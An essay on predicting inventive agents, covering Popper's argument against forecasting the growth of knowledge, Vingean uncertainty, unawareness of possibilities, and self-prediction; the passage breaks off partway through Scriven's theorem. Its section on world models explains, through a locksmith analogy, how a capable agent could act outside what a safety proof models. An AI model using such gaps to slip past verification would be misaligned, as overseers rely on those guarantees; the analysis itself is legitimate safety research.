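# Why inventive agents are hard to predict: Popper on the growth of knowledge, Vingean uncertainty, and the limits of world models

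## Actions, aims, outcomes and possibilities as objects of prediction

Philosophers of science have long asked how far anyone can foresee what an inventive agent will do, and AI safety researchers have more recently taken up the question. An inventive agent is a person, group or machine that finds ways of acting, or facts about the world, that its observers had not thought of. Examples include a research laboratory, a good burglar and a chess program that beats its own programmers. Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-British philosopher of science, argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, argue that nobody can foresee the exact actions of an agent smarter than themselves. Some engineers hope to prove AI systems safe before anyone relies on them. Such a proof requires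 a world model, which is an explicit description of how the world responds to actions, and a sufficiently inventive system might bring about situations that the model cannot represent.

This raises three questions. What did Popper show, and about which kind of prediction? What can we predict under Vingean uncertainty, where we are less sure of a capable agent's actions and more sure of their result? Can anyone list in advance the possibilities an inventive agent might create? People who answer these questions often mean different things by "predicting what it will do", which has at least five possible meanings.

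### Five things to predict about a locksmith

A householder has shut herself out and hires a locksmith. She might try to predict any of the following:

- his exact action: which tool he takes out first and what he does with it;
- his aim: to get the door open and earn his fee;
- the outcome: the door stands open by noon;
- the rate: how often, over a year of such jobs, he ends up drilling;
- the range: every situation he could bring about on her doorstep.

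A customer who hires a locksmith can be nearly certain that he will open her door without being able to name a single tool in his bag, as is usual when people hire an expert. His apprentice, who has watched the routine a hundred times, may be able to predict his next movement but not whether this particular lock will open. A neighbour across the street also expects the door to open but may be wrong about the aim, since a burglar with the same skills would use the same tools. The firm's bookkeeper knows that one job in twenty ends with the drill, but not whether this one will. The manufacturer might have a list of every way to open the lock without knowing who will try to open it on a given day.

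None of the five logically requires the others, but one is often good evidence for another. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page in an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Inferring the outcome from the aim also requires assuming that the agent is good at what it does, since a clumsy locksmith has the same aim as a skilled one but is less likely to open the lock.

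A rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold when those conditions change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. The car probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided that it keeps driving in the same conditions. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold. An inventive agent can also change its own rates, as when the locksmith learns a new trick and the bookkeeper's figure of one in twenty no longer applies.

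The range of possibilities is unlike the other objects of prediction because most of what it contains will never happen. For some games it is easy to specify. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each empty or holding a cross or a nought, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, few enough to list. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* observes that the range is no longer so easy to specify when the task is to beat a human at tic-tac-toe in the real world, where one might also bribe or distract the opponent. The rules are the same, but the list would now have to cover everything one person can do to another. Human psychology is a rich domain, meaning a field of action too complicated for the reasoner in question to know the best move.

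### Unpredictable, random, undetermined

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from predictability, though people use the two words almost interchangeably. It notes that Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability in *The Open Universe* (1982). The world is deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Whether that is so doesn't depend on anyone being around to predict anything, but whether an event is predictable depends on who is predicting it and with what.

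Determinism and predictability became linked because of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knows every force and every position in nature and can do all the calculations. Nothing in a deterministic world would be uncertain to such a being. For finite predictors who live inside the world, however, the Encyclopedia concludes that determinism and predictability have no logical connection. In a chaotic system, even a deterministic one, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle 2005) points out that each further step of the forecast therefore requires an exponential gain in the accuracy of the first measurement. Conversely, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no law fixes when a given radium atom will decay, yet physicists can say very precisely how long it takes for half of a gram to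 decay.

We can know a computer program's rules and starting state completely, so poor measurement cannot explain a failure to predict it. Whether we can foresee its behaviour depends on whether there is a shortcut. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives a simple example of one. A population starts with one bacterium, and every bacterium divides in two each generation. A program that adds the daughters one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, which is more than a billion for thirty generations. A program that doubles the total each generation needs thirty steps, and the formula 2ⁿ gives the answer directly. Anyone who has the formula can predict the first program's result long before it finishes.

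Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, holds that there is no shortcut for predicting what many systems will do. His examples are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule colours each cell according to the colours of the three cells above it. Some rules soon produce a uniform or repeating pattern. Others produce patterns that, he claims, can only be found by going through almost as many steps as the system does. Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible. If he is right, a fully deterministic program can be unpredictable to anyone who cannot run a copy faster than the original runs.

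Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram gives no formal proof of his claim and does not make clear what "as many steps" means. On every reading Tabatabaei Ghomi examines, irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases at once, extend over unlimited time, or are perfectly precise. Scientists seldom want any of these. A forecaster who cannot predict the pattern cell by cell may still predict it approximately, or predict it correctly for a large class of starting rows. Likewise, an argument that inventive agents cannot be predicted exactly leaves open whether they can be predicted roughly.

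Randomness is stronger than unpredictability. For Eagle, an event is unpredictable for a predictor if the best available method, applied to the current evidence, leaves its probability short of 1. That is a very low bar, and unpredictability in this sense comes in degrees. An event E is random when it is unpredictable to the maximum degree, so that knowing the present state of the system makes no difference:

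P(E | theory, present state) = P(E | theory)

The toss of a fair coin satisfies this condition, since the last toss doesn't help predict the next. Tomorrow's weather does not, because a fine day today makes a fine day tomorrow more likely, though not certain.

An agent that outthinks its observer is unpredictable without being random. Eagle discusses a case that the philosopher Timothy Williamson put to him, of a chess opponent so much stronger that one can anticipate only his most obvious moves. Eagle thinks the moves are not random, because nobody who takes the opponent for a planner believes that his moves are independent of the position on the board. He adds that predictability is relative to a community of predictors, which includes the opponent, who understands his own play. The first reply also applies to a machine that outplays everyone. The second applies less easily, since no human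 in the community would understand the machine's play, unless the machine counts as a member whose word the others can accept. Eagle sets aside "personal unpredictability", which reflects one individual's limits, as having little further use, but with such a machine everyone would be in that individual's position.

### A long shot and a missing entry

All of these definitions assume that the predictor has a list of what might happen and is unsure which item on it will. A predictor is in a worse position if the list itself is wrong.

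Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book about reasoning with unknown possibilities, illustrate it with a simplified episode from Australian history. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on pulling it up by hand, and she sets out her problem like this:

| | The moth eats the cactus | The moth leaves it alone |
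|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated | Cactus thrives, resources wasted |
| Keep uprooting by hand | Cactus thrives | Cactus thrives |

She can handle her uncertainty about which column is true in the ordinary way, by giving each a probability. But the table has no column in which the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself, and no row for a targeted chemical, which might have killed the cactus with less danger to the ecosystem. The real moth destroyed the cactus in the 1920s without ill effects, but some of the other species that Australians brought in to control pests turned out badly.

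A missing column is different from a column with a very small probability. If the conservationist had listed the native plants and given them one chance in a thousand, she could have used Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to calculate how much a report of chewed native leaves raised that figure. Because she never listed them, she had no probability to revise.

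The missing column is different from a column with a probability of zero, although Bayes's rule cannot give either one a positive probability. Somebody who gives an event zero probability is certain that it will not happen, and to be certain of that she must have the concept of it. The unaware conservationist lacks the concept, so she has no view on whether the event will happen. Formal theories such as *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) mark this difference by requiring that anyone aware of an event is also aware of its not happening.

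Steele and Stefánsson use "limited awareness" to cover both things that slip a person's mind and things nobody could have conceived, and they doubt that there is a sharp line between the two. The distinction still matters at the extremes, because more care can remedy only the first. The conservationist would probably have found her missing column with more time or a colleague with a checklist. The early industrialists could not have included a global greenhouse effect in their calculations, because they lacked the science to think of it. An inventive agent can surprise its observers in either way.

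### World models and what a guarantee rests on

These gaps matter in practice when someone tries to prove that an agent is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers give powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee is built from a world model, a safety specification (a formal statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that checks the system against both.

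Suppose the householder wants a guarantee that the locksmith won't break her lock. Her world model records whether the door is open or shut and whether the lock is whole or broken, so its state space, the set of all situations it can describe, has four members. The action set, the list of things the agent can do, contains picking and drilling. The model also specifies what follows from each action in each state. Picking opens the door nine times in ten and never harms the lock, while drilling always opens the door and ruins the lock. Her specification accepts only states in which the lock is whole. If the locksmith plans to pick until the door opens, the verifier can prove that no sequence of picks leads to a broken lock. This proof is a safety guarantee, which in harder cases might instead be a bound on the probability of harm.

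The proof is valid, but a pick can snap off and jam the lock, which the model assumes is impossible. The locksmith can also lift the door off its hinges, which is not in the model's set of actions. Or he can work out the shape of the key while he picks the lock, then go home and cut a copy. The householder would mind that much more than a broken lock, but her state space does not distinguish between him having a key at the end of the morning and not having one, so she could not write a specification that forbids it.

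Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should be an over-approximation, which deliberately allows more behaviour than can occur so that it includes everything that can. The model can omit irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the door, but its builders can judge a fact irrelevant only if they have thought of it.

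The same problem arises in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jenann Ismael's argument that even a full description of the world at one moment, together with the laws, does not entail the future. One must also add "and nothing else", the premise that the description leaves out nothing that could interfere. A proof inside a world model likewise assumes that the model leaves out nothing that could interfere, and the proof cannot establish that assumption.

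An engineer can allow for error in the model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a result proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. But ε has to include the chance of events that nobody put in the model, and an engineer can't use the model to estimate that chance.

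Many current world models are neural networks that learn from data how states follow from actions, so what they include and omit is learned rather than written by hand. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, warns that accurate prediction does not establish safety, since a model that learns what it needs for its task may drop facts that matter only for safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that agents learn from experience and that engineers can analyse formally to detect and correct departures from the specification. This is still a research programme, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as still challenging to construct.

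Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a real advantage, but it extends only to the assumptions that a person or learning process has represented.

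## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper stated his argument most briefly in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the view that social scientists can and should predict the course of history by discovering the laws, rhythms or trends that underlie it. His main example was Karl Marx's doctrine that feudalism must give way to capitalism, and capitalism to socialism.

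Popper's argument had a political purpose. As O'Hear explains in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2010), the historicists Popper described believed that knowing the law of a society's evolution entitled them to take large-scale political action to remove obstacles to that evolution. Popper wanted to undermine the intellectual support for such action. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained in *Historical Laws* that "historicism" already meant something else, the schools of thought that stress how unique each culture is, and that he often couldn't tell who had ever held the theory Popper was attacking. That is a fair criticism of Popper as a historian of ideas, but his argument against predicting history can be sound even if nobody held that theory.

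The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method lets us predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
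5. Therefore the basic aim of the historicists is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

Popper considered step two the decisive step. He reasoned that if human knowledge grows at all, we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. He offered a separate formal proof about predictors that try to forecast their own results.

Popper also conceded that economists and other social scientists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of an economist who has a precise description of the American economy in January 2016 and of a proposed tax cut. Barring catastrophes, she may be able to predict growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next twelve months. Popper claimed only that we cannot predict history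 to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. This qualification substantially limits his claim, and it is missing from the five numbered steps.

### What the short argument proves

To spell out the one-sentence argument, suppose that a forecaster in 1800 had known that doctors would one day know that a substance from a certain mould cures infections. People can know only what is true, so the substance must cure infections. The forecaster could have drawn that conclusion himself. He would then have known about the cure in 1800, and the doctors' later knowledge of it would not have been new.

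The same reasoning works for any statement p. Write K₀p for "we know p today" and K₁p for "we know p tomorrow". Someone who claims to know a particular future discovery is claiming

K₀(K₁p ∧ ¬K₀p)

that is, "we know today that we shall know p tomorrow and do not know it today". The first half implies that p is true, and anyone who notices this knows p today. The second half says that we don't. But there is no contradiction in

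K₀ ∃p (K₁p ∧ ¬K₀p)

which means that we know today that there is something or other we shall learn tomorrow. So the short argument defeats anyone who claims to know what a future discovery will be, and leaves alone anyone who claims to know only that there will be one.

Popper's argument also has little force against a forecaster who gives probabilities. A doctor may think it 60 per cent likely that next year's trial will show that a new drug works. She must then think it at least 60 per cent likely that the drug works, since the trial can show this only if it is true. But she doesn't know that it works, so she can still learn from the trial. She has predicted the content of a discovery without having made it, which is possible because somebody has already developed the drug and asked whether it works.

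Popper's short argument applies only to people trying to predict discoveries that would be new to them. This includes anyone forecasting the science of their own society. The argument does not rule out that a better-informed outsider could foresee what a community will discover. A chemistry teacher, for example, can predict in detail what her pupils will find out tomorrow because she learned it years ago.

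McDonough traces step two to Popper's indeterminism, his view that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. Popper did hold that view, but the short argument doesn't need it. Even in a deterministic world, nobody would know a theorem before somebody had worked it out. If a physicist calculated where the ink would fall in next year's mathematics journals, without understanding the articles, he would already have their text, and anyone able to read it would have the theorems a year early.

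Another objection is that we can predict much of what people will know in the future, because they will still know most of what we know now. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, accepts this for two kinds of fact. People will still know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and they will still know the speed of sound, at least roughly. Popper's defenders can reply that he meant knowledge that people will have and we lack. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this reply makes step two true by definition. It compares the reply to a professor's warning that his class won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question he doesn't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it cannot show that the exam contains any such questions.

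Logic indeed cannot show that anybody will discover anything, but Popper wrote "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge", which leaves it to experience to show that knowledge grows. Experience shows this well enough that the same Mises Wire essay accepts that unforeseen knowledge will probably influence history.

The harder question is how much future knowledge we cannot predict. Popper needs to show that some of the discoveries we cannot foresee will matter to history. Showing that there will be at least one unforeseen discovery is not enough, since a historicist could accept that. The stronger claim that we cannot predict any future knowledge is false, as the Rubicon example shows.

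### Knowing that there will be a discovery

Rescher thinks it is easy to predict that scientists will make a discovery and, in some cases, even that they will solve a certain problem. But he argues that nobody can say how they will solve it. He connects this with a general trade-off between how informative a forecast is and how sure of it we can be. If we estimate that a tree is about 25 feet high, we can be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that and virtually certain that it is within 10. We can be completely certain that it is between one inch and a hundred yards high, but that range is too wide to be useful. Similarly, we can be confident that future scientists will predict and control nature better than we do, but an engineer can't use that forecast to decide what to build.

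Even the amount of future discovery is hard to estimate. Rescher points out that we can estimate how much gold or oil people have yet to find because we know the size of the earth. We have no corresponding total for knowledge, so we can't work out what fraction of it we have.

He gives two reasons why the content of discoveries is hard to foresee. One is that scientists often find something other than what they were looking for. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture. They fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy, and he began studying the protective effect of weakened disease. Somebody who knew Pasteur's research plans perfectly would have predicted progress on chicken cholera and missed the more important result.

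The other reason is that a forecaster may lack the necessary concepts. People in antiquity knew a great deal about swords, but not that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity. More care would not have helped, because they lacked the concepts to even consider these facts. They also could not have understood the half-life of californium, a radioactive element, if someone had told them what it was. The doctor who gave odds on the drug trial was in a much better position, because she could at least say what she was unsure about.

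Rescher goes further, claiming that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is, because unpredictability is part of what makes it important. This seems too strong. A cheap and lasting malaria vaccine would be just as important to the people it saved if everyone had predicted it. More plausibly, discoveries that require new concepts often have large effects, and for the reason he gives, we cannot foresee such discoveries.

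### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up Popper's argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). The book criticises, among others, managers and officials who claim authority over other people on the grounds that they can predict what those people will do. MacIntyre had already spent decades criticising the human sciences, and Blakely, in *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*, traces that criticism to the anti-elitist humanism of the first British New Left.

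MacIntyre imagines two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to explain, since nobody has ever needed words for a rim, a hub or spokes. He then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

To predict a particular invention, one has to say what it is. If nobody yet has the concept, working out what it is amounts to inventing it, so nobody can predict the wheel before somebody has invented it. MacIntyre applies this argument only to radical conceptual innovation, meaning inventions and discoveries that consist mainly in a new concept. He accepts that historians may be able to explain such an innovation after it has happened.

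The restriction to new concepts is important because the wheel is an unusual invention. Once somebody has described a rim, a hub and an axle, a competent woodworker can build one. People could describe a flying machine, by contrast, long before anybody built one that flew, and most of what the successful inventors had to find out was how to make it work. Somebody who predicted aeroplanes in 1800 had not invented them. *Can we predict the future course of history?* applies Popper's reasoning to a person in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. Knowing how it would work is the most important part of this example, because somebody in 1957 who merely expected that people would one day exchange letters by computer would have left nearly all the work of invention to others.

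### How much a partial description can predict

Television is a useful test, because Mises Wire mentions people who predicted it at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. A forecaster in 1900 could have described it in more or less detail:

- Some new device will change how people spend their evenings.
- People will be able to watch distant events as they happen.
- A device will divide a picture into many small points, send the brightness of each as an electrical signal, and put the picture together again at the other end.
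- Here is the circuit diagram.

A person who can produce the circuit diagram has invented television, just as MacIntyre's forecaster invented the wheel. A person who describes the points and signals has done some of the inventing. But predicting that people would watch distant events requires no new concept, since anybody who knew the telephone could ask for the same thing with pictures. This is an outcome prediction, which gives the result without the means. It also has practical value, since a theatre owner who believed it would have had reason to worry, however the device worked.

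So MacIntyre's argument does not rule out partial descriptions, but the people who offered them may have been guessing rather than predicting. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, distinguishes a prediction from a lucky guess, which comes true but does not rest on evidence. We remember the people who foresaw television and forget those who expected devices that never arrived, so we cannot judge how reliable such forecasts are from a few successes.

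The available evidence may do little to settle a disagreement about future technology, as a case in Rescher shows. Before the discovery of nuclear fission, the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated in print about atomic bombs, while Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote that it was highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Soddy turned out to be right, but a reader at the time would have had two distinguished scientists' conflicting opinions, and neither scientist knew about fission, the process that would make the bombs possible.

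At other times the evidence is excellent. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied it should. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier independently assumed that Newton was right and that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and they calculated where that planet had to be. Galle looked there from the Berlin observatory and found Neptune, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts.

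Adams and Leverrier predicted the content of a discovery, the planet Neptune, in great detail and on good evidence. One could object that they had already made the discovery and Galle only confirmed it, but this may be a matter of words. Either way, they could make the prediction because they already had the concepts of a planet and an orbit, and Newton's theory connected them. No theory available in 1800 could be used to predict television sets or atomic bombs, and people who foresaw such things had to rely on analogy, hope or the general drift of research.

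### From unforeseen knowledge to unforeseen history

Step three does not follow from the first two steps as Popper lists them. Suppose knowledge strongly influences history, and astronomers are about to make an unforeseeable discovery about the chemistry of a distant galaxy. We could still predict next year's bread prices as well as before. The philosopher Peter Urbach questioned Popper's logic in his 1978 paper *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* To fill the gap in step three, Popper needs only one further premise, that the knowledge we cannot foresee affects the particular thing we are trying to forecast.

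McDonough supports Popper's inference with the example of the food supply, for which the premise holds. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. In his illustration, population doubles every 25 years while food production rises by a fixed amount in each period. After a century there would be sixteen times as many people and only five times as much food. The arithmetic is correct, but both rates depended on what people knew, and people later learned a great deal about growing food, managing land and limiting births. Malthus could not have allowed for these discoveries in any detail, because he didn't know what they would be.

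He could safely have predicted other things, such as that people in 1900 would still need to eat, or that a bad harvest would still tend to raise the price of bread where people could not bring in grain from elsewhere. No new knowledge would make the first false, and the second would hold even if new ships and railways left fewer such places. A forecaster who wants to avoid Popper's objection therefore has to ask, for each prediction, whether anything people might learn would make it false. Nobody can go through the possible discoveries one by one, so the forecaster needs some general reason to think that none of them would make a difference, such as a law of nature or a basic fact about human bodies.

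Mises Wire is right that Popper's conclusion is logically compatible with Marxism, since someone who can't predict everything important about the future might still know that capitalism is doomed. But a Marxist who claims to know this needs a reason to think that nothing people learn could save capitalism. Marx himself would have had trouble giving one because, as McDonough observes, capitalists learned from his books where the danger lay, which gave them the chance to change their practices and avoid a revolution.

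However, new knowledge does not always change what people do. McDonough gives the example of Johnny, a clever thirteen-year-old who has started stealing. His uncle, a policeman for 35 years, explains to him that he will end up in prison, and Johnny sincerely promises before a priest to reform. That night he robs the church's collection box, despite what he has learned about his likely future. His parents are shocked, but his uncle had doubted that the promise would last.

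McDonough tells this story in defence of Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who claimed to grasp the destiny of cultures intuitively. Popper refers to "human knowledge" in step one but only to "scientific knowledge" in step two. McDonough thinks this leaves room for another kind of knowledge, a feeling for life that can reveal a culture's fate regardless of what scientists discover.

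The story shows that step one has exceptions, but it does not help Spengler much. The uncle had seen many boys like Johnny, so he could base his pessimism on how often such boys break their promises. Spengler had only a handful of past civilisations to compare, and none of them had modern science. Popper also limited step two to rational or scientific methods, so he did not rule out correct prophecy by intuition. McDonough says that his argument does not require him to show that such intuitive knowledge exists. Until somebody does, we cannot tell it from a lucky guess.

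Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, reconstructs Popper's argument and defends it against some of its critics, but concludes that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. That historicism may lie in step one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which may stop or reverse when conditions change, and on his view it is extremely likely that knowledge will keep shaping history. But the influence of knowledge on history so far is a trend. If Popper expects it to continue, he is making a broad forecast about history from a trend, which he tells historicists not to do.

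This historicism is weak, since it predicts only more surprises. Popper could also avoid it by concluding only that nobody can predict the course of history as long as people keep learning things that change how they live. A society that gave up research and kept to its customs might become fairly predictable, and Popper's argument doesn't rule this out.

### Theoretical history without prophecy

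Step four is that if we can't predict the course of history, there can be no theoretical science of it. Whether this follows depends on what such a science is supposed to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper distinguished conditional predictions, such as "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies that Y will take place. Natural scientists mostly make conditional predictions. When astronomers prophesy an eclipse, they combine such predictions with the knowledge that the required conditions hold. They can do this centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated by empty space and keeps repeating the same motions. Societies are neither isolated nor repetitive, and the people in them keep learning.

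This is a good reason to reject a theory that prophesies revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses, but not a theory of how a lost war affects the chance of a revolution. So step four holds only if "theoretical history" means a theory that yields long-range prophecies, and the same restriction applies to step five. Some of Marx's defenders argue that he described tendencies and did not prophesy, so Popper's argument does not apply to him.

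The philosopher Alex Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, agrees with the logical positivists that additions to scientific knowledge should pass tests of predictive success. By that standard, a theory that explains every revolution afterwards but predicts nothing beforehand does not count as knowledge. But a theory that makes conditional predictions over a few years can meet the standard, and Popper allowed for such theories in his concession about economics.

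### The argument that survives

The argument is at its strongest with the missing premises put in and the overstatements taken out:

1. If knowledge keeps growing, people will make some discoveries whose content nobody can state today, often because the concepts do not yet exist.
2. Some of these discoveries will change how people live, and the details of the change will depend on what the discoveries are.
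3. So nobody can now predict with confidence any feature of the future that such discoveries might change, without a reason to think that they will leave it alone or change it in a known direction.

Past experience strongly supports the first two premises, though they are not truths of logic. The conclusion does not rule out predicting that there will be discoveries, describing an invention by what it will do, or giving odds on questions that people can already state. But anyone who makes a long-range forecast has to make assumptions about future discoveries without being able to examine them. An agronomist forecasting the harvests of 2100, for example, can study soil, rainfall and current crops, but she also has to assume something about what plant breeders will learn before then. She may have little to go on except how quickly they have raised yields in the past.

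## Why a predictor cannot forecast its own results

Popper admitted that his one-sentence argument, that we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow, was not a proof. He gave the proof in two 1950 papers titled *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, and expanded it in sections 20 to 24 of *The Open Universe*. The proof concerns self-prediction, a predictor's forecast of its own future results or choices. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper as holding that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

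### A machine that has to forecast itself

Popper argued against a doctrine he called "scientific" determinism. Laplace had imagined an all-knowing intelligence that could stand outside the world whose future it calculated. Popper replaced it with a predictor, a physical machine that takes measurements of limited accuracy, obeys the same laws as everything else and works inside the system it predicts. Baczyński (1999) explains in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* that scientific determinism is the claim that such a predictor could forecast the state of any closed physical system, from inside it, to any chosen degree of precision. To refute this claim, Popper needed only one kind of event that no predictor inside the world can forecast, and he proposed the predictor's own future results.

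An ordinary computer is enough to follow the heart of the reasoning:

1. An engineer starts a computer at noon on a calculation that takes five hours. She wants it to forecast at one o'clock what it will print at five.
2. If the computer makes its forecast by going through the same steps, it has the answer at five at the earliest, which is too late for a forecast.
3. If the computer has a shortcut, it may have the answer at one. But then it has produced the result at one, and the engineer can ask whether it could have forecast at half past twelve what it would produce at one.
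4. However many shortcuts the computer has, one of them is the quickest. It cannot have the answer before the quickest route delivers it, so it cannot forecast the first appearance of the answer.

Popper concluded that a predictor trying to forecast its own results can succeed only after it has produced them, when the forecast has become a report.

Popper also argued that a predictor cannot describe itself completely. Baczyński retells Popper's illustration of a man who draws a plan of the room he is sitting in. The plan never shows what his hand is drawing at that moment, so it is always incomplete. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find two arguments of this kind in Popper's 1950 papers. One is that a predictor cannot fully describe its own act of describing, and the other is that it cannot hold enough information about itself. They regard both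 as limits on capacity that a predictor with unlimited memory and speed would not have.

Popper's remaining argument from 1950 uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined a computer that must predict today whether, next week, it will be able to settle the consistency of the information it will have by then. The computer cannot settle whether that information is consistent, and Popper argued that it therefore cannot predict today whether it will be able to. Rummens and Cuypers answer that an engineer could build a predictor that responds to all such mathematical questions with an error message, which would make its responses predictable. They add that Popper himself seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

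The argument about the quickest route survives these criticisms, but it shows only that the computer cannot have the whole answer before working it out. The computer can often know something about the answer earlier. If it is multiplying two very long numbers that end in 2 and 3, it can establish at once that the product will end in 6. It can also forecast when it will finish, or estimate the probability of a result it has not yet calculated.

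### From one predictor to a society

To reach a conclusion about history, where many people make discoveries and act on them, Popper first extended the argument from a predictor's results to its surroundings. In Baczyński's account, a scientist who cannot predict what he will know tomorrow cannot predict how he will act, and so cannot predict the part of the world he will act on. Suppose the result of tonight's calculation will determine whether an engineer opens the gates of a dam tomorrow. Until she has done the calculation, she cannot predict whether the meadow below will flood.

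This extension depends on how much the predictor affects the thing it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who calculates the orbit of Jupiter. His body and his computer exert a gravitational pull on the planet, but one so slight that he can ignore it. The engineer's effect on the meadow is too large to ignore. Popper's argument about history likewise needed the premise that the unforeseen knowledge affects the particular thing we want to forecast.

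The argument does not require the predictor to be a single machine, and in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* Popper extended it to societies of interacting predictors. Takács reports Popper's reason in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, a 2025 preprint. Once a system obtains information about its predictor, its behaviour depends partly on what the predictor does. The two then form one system, and the predictor has to predict itself.

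In this respect, a scientific community is one large predictor, and it has a result as soon as any member has it. So the proof, like the one-sentence argument, applies only to results that are new to the whole society. The proof goes further than that argument by showing that the reasoning holds for machines as well as people and does not depend on what we mean by "know".

Baczyński notes that by the growth of knowledge Popper meant scientists coming to accept theories they now reject or have never heard of, not just the appearance of new ideas, some of which turn out to be old. This strengthens Popper's case. MacIntyre's forecaster could not predict the wheel without inventing it, but someone who can already describe a theory completely may still be unable to calculate whether scientists will accept it, if that depends on experiments nobody has done.

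The physicist Mendel Sachs objected to Popper's definition of his target. The definition requires a forecaster to be able to calculate in advance how accurate the initial measurements must be, and Sachs thought that human limitations always prevent physicists from doing this. Baczyński replies that Popper included the requirement so that a determinist could not excuse every failed forecast by blaming rough measurements. The argument about the quickest route doesn't depend on this dispute, since it would hold even with perfect measurements.

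In his review of Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith called it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. At about sixteen he had been sure that Laplace was right and that the future is fixed, like the later frames of a film. He gave up this belief because a calculator would have to be as large as the universe to contain the necessary information. He thought Popper rejected Laplace's view on similar but more coherent grounds.

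Maynard Smith disagreed with Popper about free will, which Popper hoped to support by refuting determinism. Maynard Smith said he was writing his review freely, and that physical states of his brain were causing him to write it. The self-prediction proof doesn't help settle this disagreement, because a choice can have causes that nobody inside the world could have calculated in time. Popper accepted that he could not refute the view that the universe is like a film whose later frames are already fixed. He could only show that this view does not follow from science.

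### Scriven's theorem

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven asked what happens when somebody wants to prove her predictor wrong. He started from predictions that defeat themselves once people hear them, and noticed that this can happen even if nobody announces the prediction. For example, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and has none.

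Scriven went on to a person who works out the prediction alone. Suppose that Vera goes to work by a bridge or by a ferry, and her brother tries to predict which. Scriven's theorem requires three conditions:

1. Vera chooses rationally, is able to take either route, and has to take one of them.
2. Vera is contrapredictive, which means that she wants to falsify any prediction her brother makes of her choice.
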